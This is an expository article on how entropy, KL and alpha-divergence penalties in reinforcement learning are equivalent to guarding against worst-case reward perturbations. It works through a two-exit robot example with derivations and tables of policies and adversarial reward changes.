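# Policy regularisation as protection against worst-case reward errors: the convex duality of entropy, KL and alpha-divergence penalties

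## Regularised policies and the adversary behind them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Policy regularisation is a common technique that adds a term to the agent's objective, based on how the agent spreads its choices over the available actions. The term is either a bonus for acting unpredictably or a penalty for straying from a reference way of acting.

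A regularised agent maximises reward minus a convex penalty, rather than reward alone. By convex duality, this is the same problem as maximising reward against an imagined adversary who can alter the reward function within a definite set and always picks the most harmful alteration. The penalty therefore protects the agent against errors in its reward function, but only errors within that set.

### States, actions and values

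The standard model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(a,s), and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The ordinary goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

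Suppose a robot stands at a junction with two exits. The left exit gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to a room where the robot receives a further reward of 1 and stops. The right exit gives a reward of 0.8 and ends the task. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 and going right is worth 0.8. These are the action values Q(a,s), which add the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. The state value V(s) is the average of the action values under the policy, so a robot that chooses by tossing a fair coin has V = 0.95 at the junction. The advantage of an action is Q(a,s) − V(s), which here is 0.15 for left and −0.15 for right. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two action values, 1.1 and 0.8, to plot what its adversary can do.

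If the robot goes left with probability p, its expected payoff is 0.8 + 0.3p. This is linear in p and largest at p = 1, so the best policy is to go left every time. More generally, a Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, however small the best action's advantage. Such a policy is fine if the reward estimates are right, but if going left is actually worth only 0.7, less than the 0.8 for going right, the robot makes the wrong choice on every visit.

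### Entropy bonuses and divergence penalties

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a policy is:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), with natural logarithms.

It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. For the fair coin it is log 2, about 0.693. The entropy-regularised objective adds this quantity to the reward at every step:

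maximise E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(a_t,s_t) + (1/β) H(π(·|s_t)) ) ].

The factor 1/β is the regularisation strength, so a larger β means weaker regularisation. Many papers on language models write β for the strength itself, so their β values need inverting before comparison.

Protection against reward errors is one of several reasons given for the entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, list three others from earlier work: the bonus keeps the agent exploring, links control to probabilistic inference, and makes the optimisation easier by smoothing it. They find problems with all three. The smoothing argument, for example, does not explain why solving an altered problem should yield a good solution to the original one.

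A divergence penalty needs a second ingredient, a reference policy π0, which stays fixed while the agent learns. It may be the uniform policy or a model that somebody trained earlier. The usual measure of departure from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ).

This is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if π gives some probability to an action that π0 rules out. The order of the arguments matters. With π = (0.9, 0.1) and π0 = (0.5, 0.5), KL(π‖π0) is 0.368 and KL(π0‖π) is 0.511. The names for the two orders are unreliable: Brekelmans and colleagues call the version with the agent's policy first "forward", and Eysenbach and Levine call a divergence with the policy in that same place "reverse". The penalised objective is

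maximise E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(a_t,s_t) − (1/β) KL(π(·|s_t)‖π0(·|s_t)) ) ].

With a uniform reference policy over n actions, the KL divergence equals log n − H(π). The entropy bonus and the KL penalty therefore give the same optimal policy, but their objectives differ by (log n)/β at every step. This constant changes which reward errors the policy withstands.

The best policy under a KL penalty weights each action by π0(a|s) exp(β Q(a,s)) and rescales the weights to sum to one. For the robot at the junction, a uniform reference policy gives the following figures.

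| β | Probability of going left | Expected reward | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.507 | 0.952 | 0.001 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.972 | 0.011 | 0.961 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 1.086 | 0.050 | 1.036 |

The last column is the soft value of the junction, the largest regularised payoff available there. It equals (1/β) log Σ_a π0(a|s) exp(β Q(a,s)). As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches 0.95, the average under the reference policy, and as β grows, it approaches 1.1, the value of the best action. Between those limits, the robot gives up some expected reward to stay unpredictable, which protects it against an adversary that changes the rewards.

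### Planning for the worst reward

A reward function is often a guess. Eysenbach and Levine mention a designer who is unsure what the right reward is, users whose wants differ from one interaction to the next, and a medical robot that cannot observe the true cause of an illness. Robust optimisation deals with such doubt by replacing the single reward function with a set R of candidates and choosing the policy whose worst case is best:

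max over π of min over r' in R of E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r'(a_t,s_t) ].

One can read this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy, and an adversary who knows the policy then picks the reward function from R that minimises the policy's expected total reward. Randomising can help because the adversary knows the agent's probabilities but not which action will be drawn next. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can exploit a player who always plays rock, but not one who plays all three moves with equal probability.

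The robot example shows the same effect numerically. Let R contain two candidates for the payoffs of left and right: the original (1.1, 0.8) and an alternative (0.7, 1.0). A robot that always goes left may get only 0.7, and one that always goes right may get only 0.8. If it goes left with probability 1/3, its expected payoff is 0.9 under either candidate. No other policy has a better worst case, because changing this probability lowers the expected payoff under one candidate.

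It is convenient to describe an altered reward by its difference from the original. Let Δr(a,s) be the amount that the adversary subtracts, so that

r' = r − Δr.

Δr is subtracted from the reward, so a negative Δr is an increase. The alternative candidate above has Δr = (0.4, −0.2), so the reward for going left falls by 0.4 and the reward for going right rises by 0.2. The feasible set contains the perturbations Δr that the adversary may choose, and the robust set contains the resulting modified rewards r'. For a given policy, the worst-case perturbation is the feasible Δr that lowers its expected reward most.

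### The convex conjugate

Nothing so far connects this game with a KL penalty, in which no adversary appears. The link is an operation from convex analysis, the convex conjugate or Legendre–Fenchel transform. For a convex function Ω, the conjugate is

Ω*(y) = sup over x of ⟨x, y⟩ − Ω(x),

where sup means the least upper bound (the maximum, when there is one) and ⟨x, y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. With a single variable it is just xy.

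For the convex function f(x) = x²/2, f*(3) is the maximum of 3x − x²/2 over x. The derivative is 3 − x, so the maximum is at x = 3 and f*(3) = 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. The same steps for any y give f*(y) = y²/2.

A ruler with slope 3, raised from underneath the bowl without tilting, first touches it at x = 3. In that position, the ruler crosses the vertical axis at −4.5. The conjugate f* describes the function's tangents by their slopes, and f*(y) is the depth below zero at which the tangent of slope y meets the vertical axis.

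We can rebuild f from its conjugate f*. The tangent of slope y has height xy − f*(y) at the point x. Every tangent lies on or below the graph of f, and at each point one of them touches it, so f is the supremum of its tangents: f(x) = sup over y of [xy − f*(y)]. Taking the conjugate twice therefore returns the original function, for every convex function that meets mild technical conditions.

A second conjugate pair matters more for KL penalties. For f(x) = e^x and positive y, the derivative of xy − e^x is zero at x = log y, so the conjugate is y log y − y. Because a KL penalty contains terms of the form π log π, exponentials appear on the adversary's side.

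### The central claim

Now apply the rebuilding step to a penalty on the policy. Write Ω(π) for the whole penalty in one state, weight included, and ⟨π, r⟩ for the expected reward there. The penalty is the upper edge of its tangents, so Ω(π) is the maximum over Δr of ⟨π, Δr⟩ − Ω*(Δr). Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding a minimum of the negatives, hence

⟨π, r⟩ − Ω(π) = min over Δr of [ ⟨π, r − Δr⟩ + Ω*(Δr) ].

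The penalty on the left is a convex function of the policy, and its tangents are linear. A linear penalty on the policy's probabilities has the same form as a change in the reward, so the slope of each tangent corresponds to a reward perturbation Δr. On the right, the adversary chooses Δr and incurs a penalty of Ω*(Δr).

One further step turns this price into a fixed limit on what the adversary may choose; for a KL penalty, the limit is a cap on an average of exponentials of Δr. Brekelmans and colleagues put the result at the centre of their paper. In the case of a KL penalty it reads

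max over π of E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( r − (1/β) log(π/π0) ) ] = max over π of min over r' in the robust set of E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r' ].

The regularised objective for a policy equals its lowest expected reward over a set of altered rewards. The penalty, its strength and the reference policy determine how far those rewards may differ from the original. Because the equality holds for every policy, a policy that maximises the regularised objective also maximises the worst-case expected reward. Its expected reward under any altered reward r' in the set is at least the value of the regularised objective.

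For the robot with β = 1, the objective in the table is 0.961. In the regularised reading, this is an expected reward of 0.972 minus a penalty of 0.011. In the adversarial reading, 0.961 is the expected reward after the adversary has reduced it as far as it can, and there is no penalty.

The argument also applies to sequences of decisions, because expected discounted reward is still linear in the policy's occupancy measure μ(a,s), the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state-action pair.

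### Who found what

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) shows that, in a single decision, an agent with a KL penalty is in effect playing against an imaginary adversary. The adversary reduces the agent's payoffs, subject to a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction, and does best by making all the agent's options equally good. In 2019 Eysenbach and Levine proved a similar equivalence for sequences of decisions with a Shannon entropy bonus. They built on a 2004 theorem of Grünwald and Dawid, which shows that maximising entropy is equivalent to minimising worst-case loss in prediction. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) adds disturbances to the environment's dynamics. For these it proves only a lower bound on worst-case performance, which requires the agent to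 train on a more pessimistic reward.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the duality to any convex regulariser and showed that the policy that is optimal with the regulariser is also optimal without it under the worst-case reward. They describe the 2019 paper as the first attempt at such a result, although Ortega and Lee had published the one-step case in 2014. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, started instead from a chosen set of uncertain rewards and derived the regulariser that protects against it. They also found that uncertain transitions require an extra term that depends on the value function. Brekelmans and colleagues (2022) combined these lines of work. They derived the adversary's feasible set for KL and the wider family of alpha-divergences,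 and traced some odd conclusions in the earlier work on entropy bonuses to the lack of a reference policy.

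## Deriving the set of reward perturbations for a KL penalty

A single decision in a single state is enough to derive the adversary's feasible set. Ortega and Lee work in this setting too, because one can treat a sequence of decisions as a single choice of a complete plan. With no later states to consider, r(a) is the whole payoff of action a, and the state drops out of the notation. The agent maximises

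Σ_a π(a) r(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖π0).

### The penalty as a maximum

The conjugate is easiest to find if the penalty has a value for every list of non-negative numbers x(a), including lists that do not sum to one. Brekelmans and colleagues extend it as follows:

Ω(x) = (1/β) Σ_a [ x(a) log( x(a)/π0(a) ) − x(a) + π0(a) ].

If x is a policy, then x and π0 both sum to one, the last two terms cancel, and the ordinary KL penalty remains. The conjugate Ω*(Δr) is the largest value of Σ_a x(a) Δr(a) − Ω(x) over all such lists. Each x(a) appears only in its own part of the sum, so one can differentiate one action at a time. The derivative is Δr(a) − (1/β) log( x(a)/π0(a) ), which is zero at

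x(a) = π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)).

At this point log(x(a)/π0(a)) equals βΔr(a), so the terms containing x(a)Δr(a) cancel. What is left is

Ω*(Δr) = (1/β) [ Σ_a π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) − 1 ].

The sum in the brackets is the average of exp(βΔr) under the reference policy, or the exponential average for short. Husain and colleagues give the same expression, the exponential average minus one, for a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

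Taking the conjugate a second time returns the penalty, now written as a maximum:

(1/β) KL(π‖π0) = max over Δr of { Σ_a π(a) Δr(a) − (1/β) [ Σ_a π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) − 1 ] }.

The derivative with respect to Δr(a) is π(a) − π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)). Setting it to zero gives the worst-case perturbation for the policy π:

Δr(a) = (1/β) log( π(a)/π0(a) ).

The adversary therefore lowers the reward of actions the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, raises the reward of actions the agent takes less often, and leaves the reward unchanged when the two probabilities are equal.

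### From a price to a limit

Substituting the maximum into the agent's objective gives the KL version of the game between agent and adversary:

max over π of min over Δr of { Σ_a π(a) [ r(a) − Δr(a) ] + (1/β) [ Σ_a π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) − 1 ] }.

The second term penalises the adversary for its perturbation. Reward increases lower this penalty by at most 1/β, however large they are.

In this version the adversary may choose any perturbation but incurs a penalty for it. The robust set instead needs a hard limit, which we can find by calculating the adversary's penalty for the worst-case perturbation. For that perturbation, π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) equals π(a), so the average of exp(βΔr(a)) under π0 is the sum of the agent's action probabilities, which is one, and the penalty is zero.

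The adversary's penalty is zero at its optimum for every policy. To see why, suppose the adversary adds the same small constant c to every Δr(a). The agent's expected reward falls by exactly c, since its probabilities sum to one, while the exponential average grows by a factor of exp(βc). If the average is below one, the extra damage exceeds the extra penalty, so the adversary gains by increasing its cuts, and if the average is above one, it gains by reducing them. At the optimum the average is therefore exactly one, which makes the penalty zero.

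The limit that replaces the price is

Σ_a π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1.

To check that nothing changes, go back to the penalty as a maximum. A maximum is at least as large as each of its candidates, so every perturbation satisfies

Σ_a π(a) Δr(a) ≤ (1/β) KL(π‖π0) + price.

If a perturbation meets the limit, its price is zero or negative, so it lowers the agent's expected reward by at most (1/β) KL(π‖π0). The worst-case perturbation lowers it by exactly that much and also meets the limit. The adversary with a firm limit and no price therefore does the same damage as the adversary with a price and no limit:

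The expected reward minus the KL penalty equals the worst-case expected reward over a set of perturbations Δr: Σ_a π(a) r(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖π0) = min_Δr Σ_a π(a) [ r(a) − Δr(a) ], where the minimum is over all Δr with Σ_a π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1.

The exponential average must be at most one. If it had to be at least one, the adversary could cut every reward without limit. An appendix to Brekelmans and colleagues' paper reverses this inequality when it describes how to plot the set. It places the interior at perturbations greater than or equal to the boundary values, but the paper's constraint places it at smaller ones.

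Other authors have since derived sets of rewards from regularisers in the same way. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this method to a bonus for visiting many different states, and *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to an objective that accounts for reward shaping, which adds reward terms to guide learning.

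### The robot at the junction

The robot's two exits are worth r = (1.1, 0.8), left first. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the best regularised policy is π = (0.574, 0.426). The worst-case perturbation is

Δr(left) = log(0.574/0.5) = 0.139 and Δr(right) = log(0.426/0.5) = −0.161.

The adversary subtracts 0.139 from the left exit's reward and adds 0.161 to the right exit's. The exponential average is (1.149 + 0.851)/2 = 1, so the perturbation is exactly on the limit. The modified rewards are 1.1 − 0.139 = 0.961 and 0.8 + 0.161 = 0.961, which is also the value of the regularised objective.

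With β = 10 the policy is (0.953, 0.047). The logarithms are larger, but the adversary divides them by 10, which gives Δr = (0.064, −0.236) and a modified reward of 1.036 for each exit.

| β | Probability of going left | Δr for left | Δr for right | Modified reward of each exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.507 | 0.149 | −0.151 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.139 | −0.161 | 0.961 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.064 | −0.236 | 1.036 |

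The perturbations for β = 0.1 and β = 1 are similar, although the adversary has far more freedom at β = 0.1. The agent responds by staying near the fair coin, which leaves the adversary little to exploit.

At β = 10 the increase is more than three times the cut, but the agent still loses 0.050 on average because it goes left 95% of the time. An agent that followed the reference policy would gain 0.086 on average from the same change. In general, the worst-case perturbation lowers the average reward under π by (1/β) KL(π‖π0) and raises the average reward under π0 by (1/β) KL(π0‖π).

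Ortega and Lee report different numbers for the same game because they leave the factor 1/β out of the adversary's penalty. Their adversary's best costs are (1/β) log( π(a)/(βπ0(a)) ), which equal Δr(a) minus the constant (log β)/β. The two versions agree at β = 1, but at β = 10 the constant is 0.230, so the costs become (−0.166, −0.466) and the adversary seems to be raising both rewards. The optimal policy is the same in both versions, but only the version with the factor 1/β has a penalty of zero at the worst case, so Ortega and Lee's costs need the constant added back before they can be read as reward errors.

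### Which perturbations are feasible

The limit depends on π0 and β but not on π. The agent's choice of policy affects which feasible perturbation hurts it most, but not which perturbations are feasible. The same set of rewards therefore applies to every policy, as in ordinary robust optimisation. Brekelmans and colleagues write the set with a subscript π, which can suggest that it varies with the policy.

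Within the set, the adversary has to pay for cuts with increases, on worsening terms. At the junction with β = 1, it can cut the left exit by 0.1 if it raises the right exit by at least 0.111. A cut of 0.5 requires an increase of 1.046. A cut of 0.693, which is log 2, is out of reach, because exp(0.693)/2 already equals one and leaves no room for the right exit's positive term. More generally, the reward of an action can never fall by as much as

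(1/β) log( 1/π0(a) )

while the reference policy gives any probability to other actions. For β = 10 this ceiling at the junction is only 0.069.

The largest possible cut is smaller for actions that the reference policy favours. Brekelmans and colleagues also plot the set for π0 = (2/3, 1/3). With β = 1, the adversary can then cut the left exit's reward by at most 0.405 and the right exit's by at most 1.099. The regularised value rises to 1.010 because the reference policy favours the better exit, but the agent has less protection against a cut to that exit. If the reference policy never takes some action, the adversary can cut that action's reward without limit. Any policy that takes the action then has a worst-case value of minus infinity, which matches its infinite KL penalty.

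In a problem with many states, the limit applies to each state separately, so the adversary cannot offset a reward cut in one state by raising rewards in another. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* draws a related contrast between an entropy bonus on the policy, which protects mainly against local changes in particular states, and a bonus on the spread of visited states, which gives more protection against global changes.

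### Why the average reward cannot fall

Jensen's inequality holds that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The exponential is convex, so every feasible perturbation satisfies

exp( β Σ_a π0(a) Δr(a) ) ≤ Σ_a π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1,

and therefore Σ_a π0(a) Δr(a) ≤ 0. The average reward under the reference policy cannot fall. Unless the rewards of all the actions that π0 takes stay the same, it has to rise. For small perturbations the necessary rise is about β/2 times the average squared perturbation.

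This excludes some ordinary mistakes. If a designer has overestimated every reward by 0.01, the true reward function lies outside the robust set, whatever the value of β. The same is true if the designer has overestimated the reward for one action and got the rest right. In the example that opened the case for caution, going left is worth 0.7 instead of 1.1 and going right is still worth 0.8. The perturbation is (0.4, 0), and its exponential average at β = 1 is 1.246. The regularised policy earns 0.743 under these rewards, well below the 0.961 guaranteed inside the set. The earlier alternative for the robot's rewards, (0.7, 1.0), is also outside the set, because it lowers the average reward from 0.95 to 0.85.

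For a perturbation outside the set, the agent's expected reward still has a lower bound, but a weaker one. Subtracting (1/β) log of the exponential average from every entry of Δr moves the perturbation onto the set's boundary, so the expected reward can fall below the regularised value by at most that amount. For the perturbation (0.4, 0), the amount is 0.220 and the lower bound is 0.741, just under the 0.743 that the robot earns. The bound falls as the overestimate of an action's reward grows.

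### How β shapes the set

With two actions, one can draw the robust set on a plane, with the modified reward for left on the horizontal axis and for right on the vertical axis. The set is the region above and to the right of a boundary curve, which passes through the original reward (1.1, 0.8) because Δr = 0 has an exponential average of exactly one.

For a given policy, modified rewards with the same expected value lie on a line with slope −π(left)/π(right). The adversary slides this line down and to the left until it is about to leave the set, and the last point of contact is the worst case. For the optimal policies, the slope is −1.35 at β = 1 and −20.1 at β = 10, and the two modified rewards are equal at the point of contact. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the boundary's slope at that point gives the policy's action probabilities.

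The curve changes shape with β. As β approaches zero, exp(βΔr) approaches 1 + βΔr, and the limit becomes

Σ_a π0(a) Δr(a) ≤ 0.

This is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. With two actions and a uniform reference, the boundary is a line with slope −1. The adversary can now cut one reward by any amount if it raises the other by the same amount. It can therefore do unlimited damage to any policy that differs from π0, by cutting the rewards of the actions that the policy takes more often than π0 does and raising the others. Only the reference policy is safe, so the agent copies it and receives 0.95.

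As β grows, the largest entry of Δr dominates the exponential average. In the limit, Δr(a) ≤ 0 must hold for every action that π0 takes with positive probability, so the adversary cannot lower the reward of any such action. On the plane, the curve bends into a corner at (1.1, 0.8). If the agent always goes left, the adversary can do no worse than leave the left reward unchanged, so the agent again maximises the original reward.

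The sets are nested between these limits, so a perturbation that is feasible at one β is also feasible at every smaller positive β. For example, Δr = (0.3, −0.5) changes the payoffs to (0.8, 1.3) and is feasible for β up to about 1.3. The policy for β = 1 earns 1.013 under these rewards, above its guaranteed 0.961. The policy for β = 10 earns only 0.824, below its regularised value of 1.036, which is possible because the perturbation lies outside its set. A stronger penalty protects against more reward functions but guarantees a lower value.

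### Why the agent becomes indifferent

The equal modified rewards in the table follow from the structure of the game. Suppose the adversary had to move first, and the agent could pick the best action after seeing the modified rewards. The adversary would want the highest modified reward to be as low as possible. To hold every action at or below some level c, it must subtract at least r(a) − c from each. Putting Δr(a) = r(a) − c into the limit gives

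exp(−βc) Σ_a π0(a) exp(βr(a)) ≤ 1, or c ≥ (1/β) log Σ_a π0(a) exp(βr(a)).

The right-hand side is the soft value, so the adversary can lower the best action's value to the soft value but no further. To do this, it must make all the actions that the reference policy takes equally good. The agent also guarantees itself the soft value when it moves first, so the order of moves makes no difference.

Ortega and Lee prove the same point by contradiction. They swap the order of moves and note that the agent gives probability only to actions with the highest modified reward. If some action had a lower modified reward, its probability would be zero. The adversary's best cost for that action contains the logarithm of this probability, so the cost would be minus infinity and the action's modified reward would be infinite. This contradicts the assumption that its modified reward was lower, so all the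 modified rewards must be equal.

They connect this with the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. If a player randomises in equilibrium, the opponent's strategy must make that player indifferent between the actions it mixes. Here the agent is indifferent between left and right because each is worth 0.961 after the perturbation. Economists would call this amount the certainty equivalent, the sure payoff the agent values as much as the uncertain choice.

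Policies can differ in quality despite the robot's indifference, because the adversary chooses its perturbation after seeing the policy. Against the fixed perturbation (0.139, −0.161), a robot that always went left would still receive 0.961. But an adversary that saw this policy would raise the reward at the right exit without bound, which would not help the robot because it never goes there, and cut the reward at the left exit by almost 0.693. The robot's guaranteed payoff would drop to 0.407.

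The equality also fails for policies that are not optimal. If the robot goes left with probability 0.9 at β = 1, the worst-case perturbation is (0.588, −1.609), and the modified rewards are 0.512 for left and 2.409 for right. The robot's expected reward is 0.702, and it would do better against this perturbation by going right more often. Unequal modified rewards under a KL penalty therefore indicate that the policy is not optimal for its reward, reference policy and β.

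## Alpha-divergences and how the choice of α changes the set

The KL divergence is one of the alpha-divergences, a family of measures of how far one policy lies from another. Other members give the adversary a different feasible set. Some also let the optimal policy give an action zero probability, which a KL penalty never does unless the reference policy already gives that action zero probability. A single decision is again enough to show this, so the notation omits the state.

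For any α other than 0 and 1, the alpha-divergence of a policy from the reference policy is

D_α(π‖π0) = [ Σ_a π(a)^α π0(a)^(1−α) − 1 ] / [ α(α − 1) ].

The alpha-divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. At α = 1 the formula gives 0/0, but its limit is KL(π‖π0), the penalty used so far. As α approaches 0, the limit is the reverse, KL(π0‖π). At α = 2 the divergence is half the chi-squared divergence, ½ Σ_a (π(a) − π0(a))²/π0(a), and at α = 1/2 it is 4(1 − Σ_a √(π(a)π0(a))), which is symmetric in the two policies. For π = (0.9, 0.1) and a uniform reference policy, the values are 0.511 as α → 0, 0.422 at α = 1/2, 0.368 at α = 1 and 0.320 at α = 2. Brekelmans and colleagues write the same quantity with the reference policy first.

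Alpha-divergences differ most in how they treat actions that one policy takes and the other does not. For α ≥ 1, the divergence is infinite if π takes an action that π0 never takes. For α ≤ 0, it is infinite if π drops an action that π0 takes. For 0 < α < 1, it never exceeds 1/(α(1 − α)). *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) gives an example from language models in which the divergence grows without bound as α approaches 1, because the model gives every possible reply some probability and the target distribution gives many of them none.

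Two functions take over the roles of the logarithm and the exponential:

log_α(u) = (u^(α−1) − 1)/(α − 1) and exp_α(u) = [1 + (α − 1)u]_+^(1/(α−1)),

where [x]_+ is the larger of x and 0. Each function undoes the other, and as α approaches 1 they become the ordinary logarithm and exponential. At α = 2 they are simply u − 1 and [1 + u]_+. The ordinary logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but log_2(0) is only −1, and this is why policies with an α = 2 penalty can drop actions.

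### The feasible set for any α

The KL adversary obeys a cap on the average of exp(βΔr) under the reference policy. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β turns the cap into

(1/β) log Σ_a π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the soft value of the perturbation itself, treated as a reward. In this form the condition carries over to every α. A perturbation is feasible if its soft value is at most zero:

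max over π of { Σ_a π(a)Δr(a) − (1/β) D_α(π‖π0) } ≤ 0.

An allowed perturbation can lower a policy's average reward by at most that policy's penalty. A divergence that is smaller for every policy therefore gives the adversary a smaller set of perturbations. The reference policy has zero penalty, so its average reward cannot fall, whatever the value of α.

*Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a more general version. If the soft value of the perturbation may be as high as some number ε, the worst case lowers the agent's payoff by its usual penalty plus ε. This can close one of the gaps in the guarantee. For example, overestimating every reward by 0.01 is a perturbation with a soft value of exactly 0.01 for every α and β, so setting ε = 0.01 includes it in the set. The best policy stays the same, and the guaranteed payoff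 of the single decision falls by 0.01.

### The worst case and the correction ψ

For a given policy π, the worst-case perturbation should lower the expected reward by the full penalty, (1/β) D_α(π‖π0). Consider the amount by which a policy x's penalty exceeds its loss:

(1/β) D_α(x‖π0) − Σ_a x(a)Δr(a).

Feasibility requires this margin to be at least zero for every policy x, and the worst case for π makes it exactly zero at x = π. The policy π therefore minimises the margin. At a minimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot change the margin to first order, so its derivative must be the same for all the actions that π takes. The derivative of D_α with respect to x(a) is log_α(x(a)/π0(a)) plus a constant, which gives

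Δr(a) = (1/β) log_α( π(a)/π0(a) ) + ψ,

where ψ is the same number for every action.

To find ψ, average both sides under π. From the definitions, the average of log_α(π/π0) is αD_α(π‖π0), so the first term lowers the expected reward by (α/β) D_α. The total has to be (1/β) D_α, and ψ makes up the difference:

ψ = (1/β)(1 − α) D_α(π‖π0).

For KL, where α is 1, the average of the logarithm equals the divergence, so ψ is zero. When α is above 1, the first term exceeds the divergence and ψ is negative. When α is between 0 and 1, the first term is smaller than the divergence and ψ is positive. Brekelmans and colleagues derive ψ by differentiating the penalty with respect to the occupancy measure. A worked example in their appendix gives the formula with an extra minus sign but then uses a value with the correct sign.

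### Why the best policy has no general formula

For the policy that maximises the regularised objective, the modified rewards r(a) − Δr(a) of all the actions it takes equal the soft value V of the original rewards. Substituting the worst case and solving for the policy gives

π(a) = π0(a) exp_α( β(r(a) − c) ), with c = V + ψ.

With the ordinary exponential, exp(β(r − c)) is exp(βr) divided by exp(βc), so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one accounts for the unknown constant c. The α-exponential does not factor in this way. The constant stays inside the brackets, and its value depends on the policy one is trying to compute.

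This causes little difficulty in practice. The probabilities fall as c rises, so a computer can search for the value at which they sum to one. Some neural networks use the same function to determine which parts of a text to attend to, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on its threshold. The boundary of the feasible set is harder to compute. Brekelmans and colleagues drew theirs by trying many pairs of perturbations and solving an optimisation problem for each.

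### Mean and variance at α = 2

The α = 2 penalty does allow a formula, provided every action keeps a positive probability. Let m be the average of Δr under π0 and v its variance. The policy that attains the soft value of Δr is then

π(a) = π0(a)[ 1 + β(Δr(a) − m) ].

Under this policy the average of Δr is m + βv, and the penalty is βv/2. The soft value is the difference, so the feasible set is

m + (β/2)v ≤ 0.

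The adversary may change the reward by different amounts for different actions, but it must raise the average reward by β/2 times the variance of those changes.

The formula holds as long as no bracket is negative, meaning no entry of Δr lies more than 1/β below the mean. Otherwise it overstates the soft value, because it uses a "policy" with negative probabilities, which has more freedom than any real policy. A perturbation that passes the mean-variance test is always feasible, but one that fails may still be feasible if it contains a very large reward increase.

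Statisticians know a closely related result from distributionally robust optimisation, which plans for the worst probability distribution within some distance of an estimated one. For a chi-squared distance, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the worst expected loss is at most the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) shows that the bound is exact when the variance is large enough compared with the most extreme value, a condition that again keeps the probabilities from turning negative. These results contain a standard deviation instead of a variance because they use a fixed radius, whereas the soft value uses a penalty.

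The KL condition agrees with the mean-variance condition for small perturbations. Expanding its logarithm gives

m + (β/2)v + (β²/6)κ + … ≤ 0,

where κ is the third central moment of Δr, positive when the perturbation includes a few unusually large cuts. The survey of distributionally robust optimisation makes the general point that most divergences of this type look like chi-squared when the two distributions are close. Every α-divergence is approximately ½ Σ_a (π(a) − π0(a))²/π0(a) near the reference policy, so the choice of α hardly matters for an agent that stays there.

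The choice of α matters a great deal for large cuts to the rewards of rare actions. Take β = 10 and an action to which the reference policy gives a probability of one in a million. At α = 2, an adversary can cut that action's reward by 5 if it raises the reward of everything else by about 0.00013. A cut of 100 requires an increase of about 0.05. Under KL even the cut of 5 is impossible, because the exponential term for that action is exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. Even when weighted by one in a million, this term keeps the average above one, however much the other rewards rise. The two cases differ because the increase needed at α = 2 depends on the variance, which grows with the square of the cut, while the term in the KL condition grows exponentially.

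### The robot at α = 2

The robot's exits are still worth r = (1.1, 0.8), with a uniform reference policy. The average reward is 0.95, so at β = 1 the best policy for α = 2 is

π = ( 0.5 × (1 + 0.15), 0.5 × (1 − 0.15) ) = (0.575, 0.425).

The divergence is 0.01125, so ψ = −0.01125. The α-logarithms are 0.15 and −0.15, and the worst-case perturbation is (0.13875, −0.16125). Both modified rewards are 0.96125. Under both KL and α = 1/2, the robot goes left with probability 0.574 and both exits are worth 0.961, so the three penalties give almost the same results at this strength.

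At β = 10 the formula would give probabilities of 1.25 and −0.25. The bracket for the right exit is negative, so the robot never goes right, and c has to move until the left exit alone has a probability of one. This happens at c = 1.0. The divergence of π = (1, 0) from the uniform policy is 0.5, hence ψ = −0.05, and

Δr(left) = 0.1 × (2 − 1) − 0.05 = 0.05 and Δr(right) = 0.1 × (0 − 1) − 0.05 = −0.15.

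| α (at β = 10) | Probability of going left | Δr for left | Δr for right | Modified reward, left | Modified reward, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.901 | 0.072 | −0.228 | 1.028 | 1.028 |
| 1 (KL) | 0.953 | 0.064 | −0.236 | 1.036 | 1.036 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

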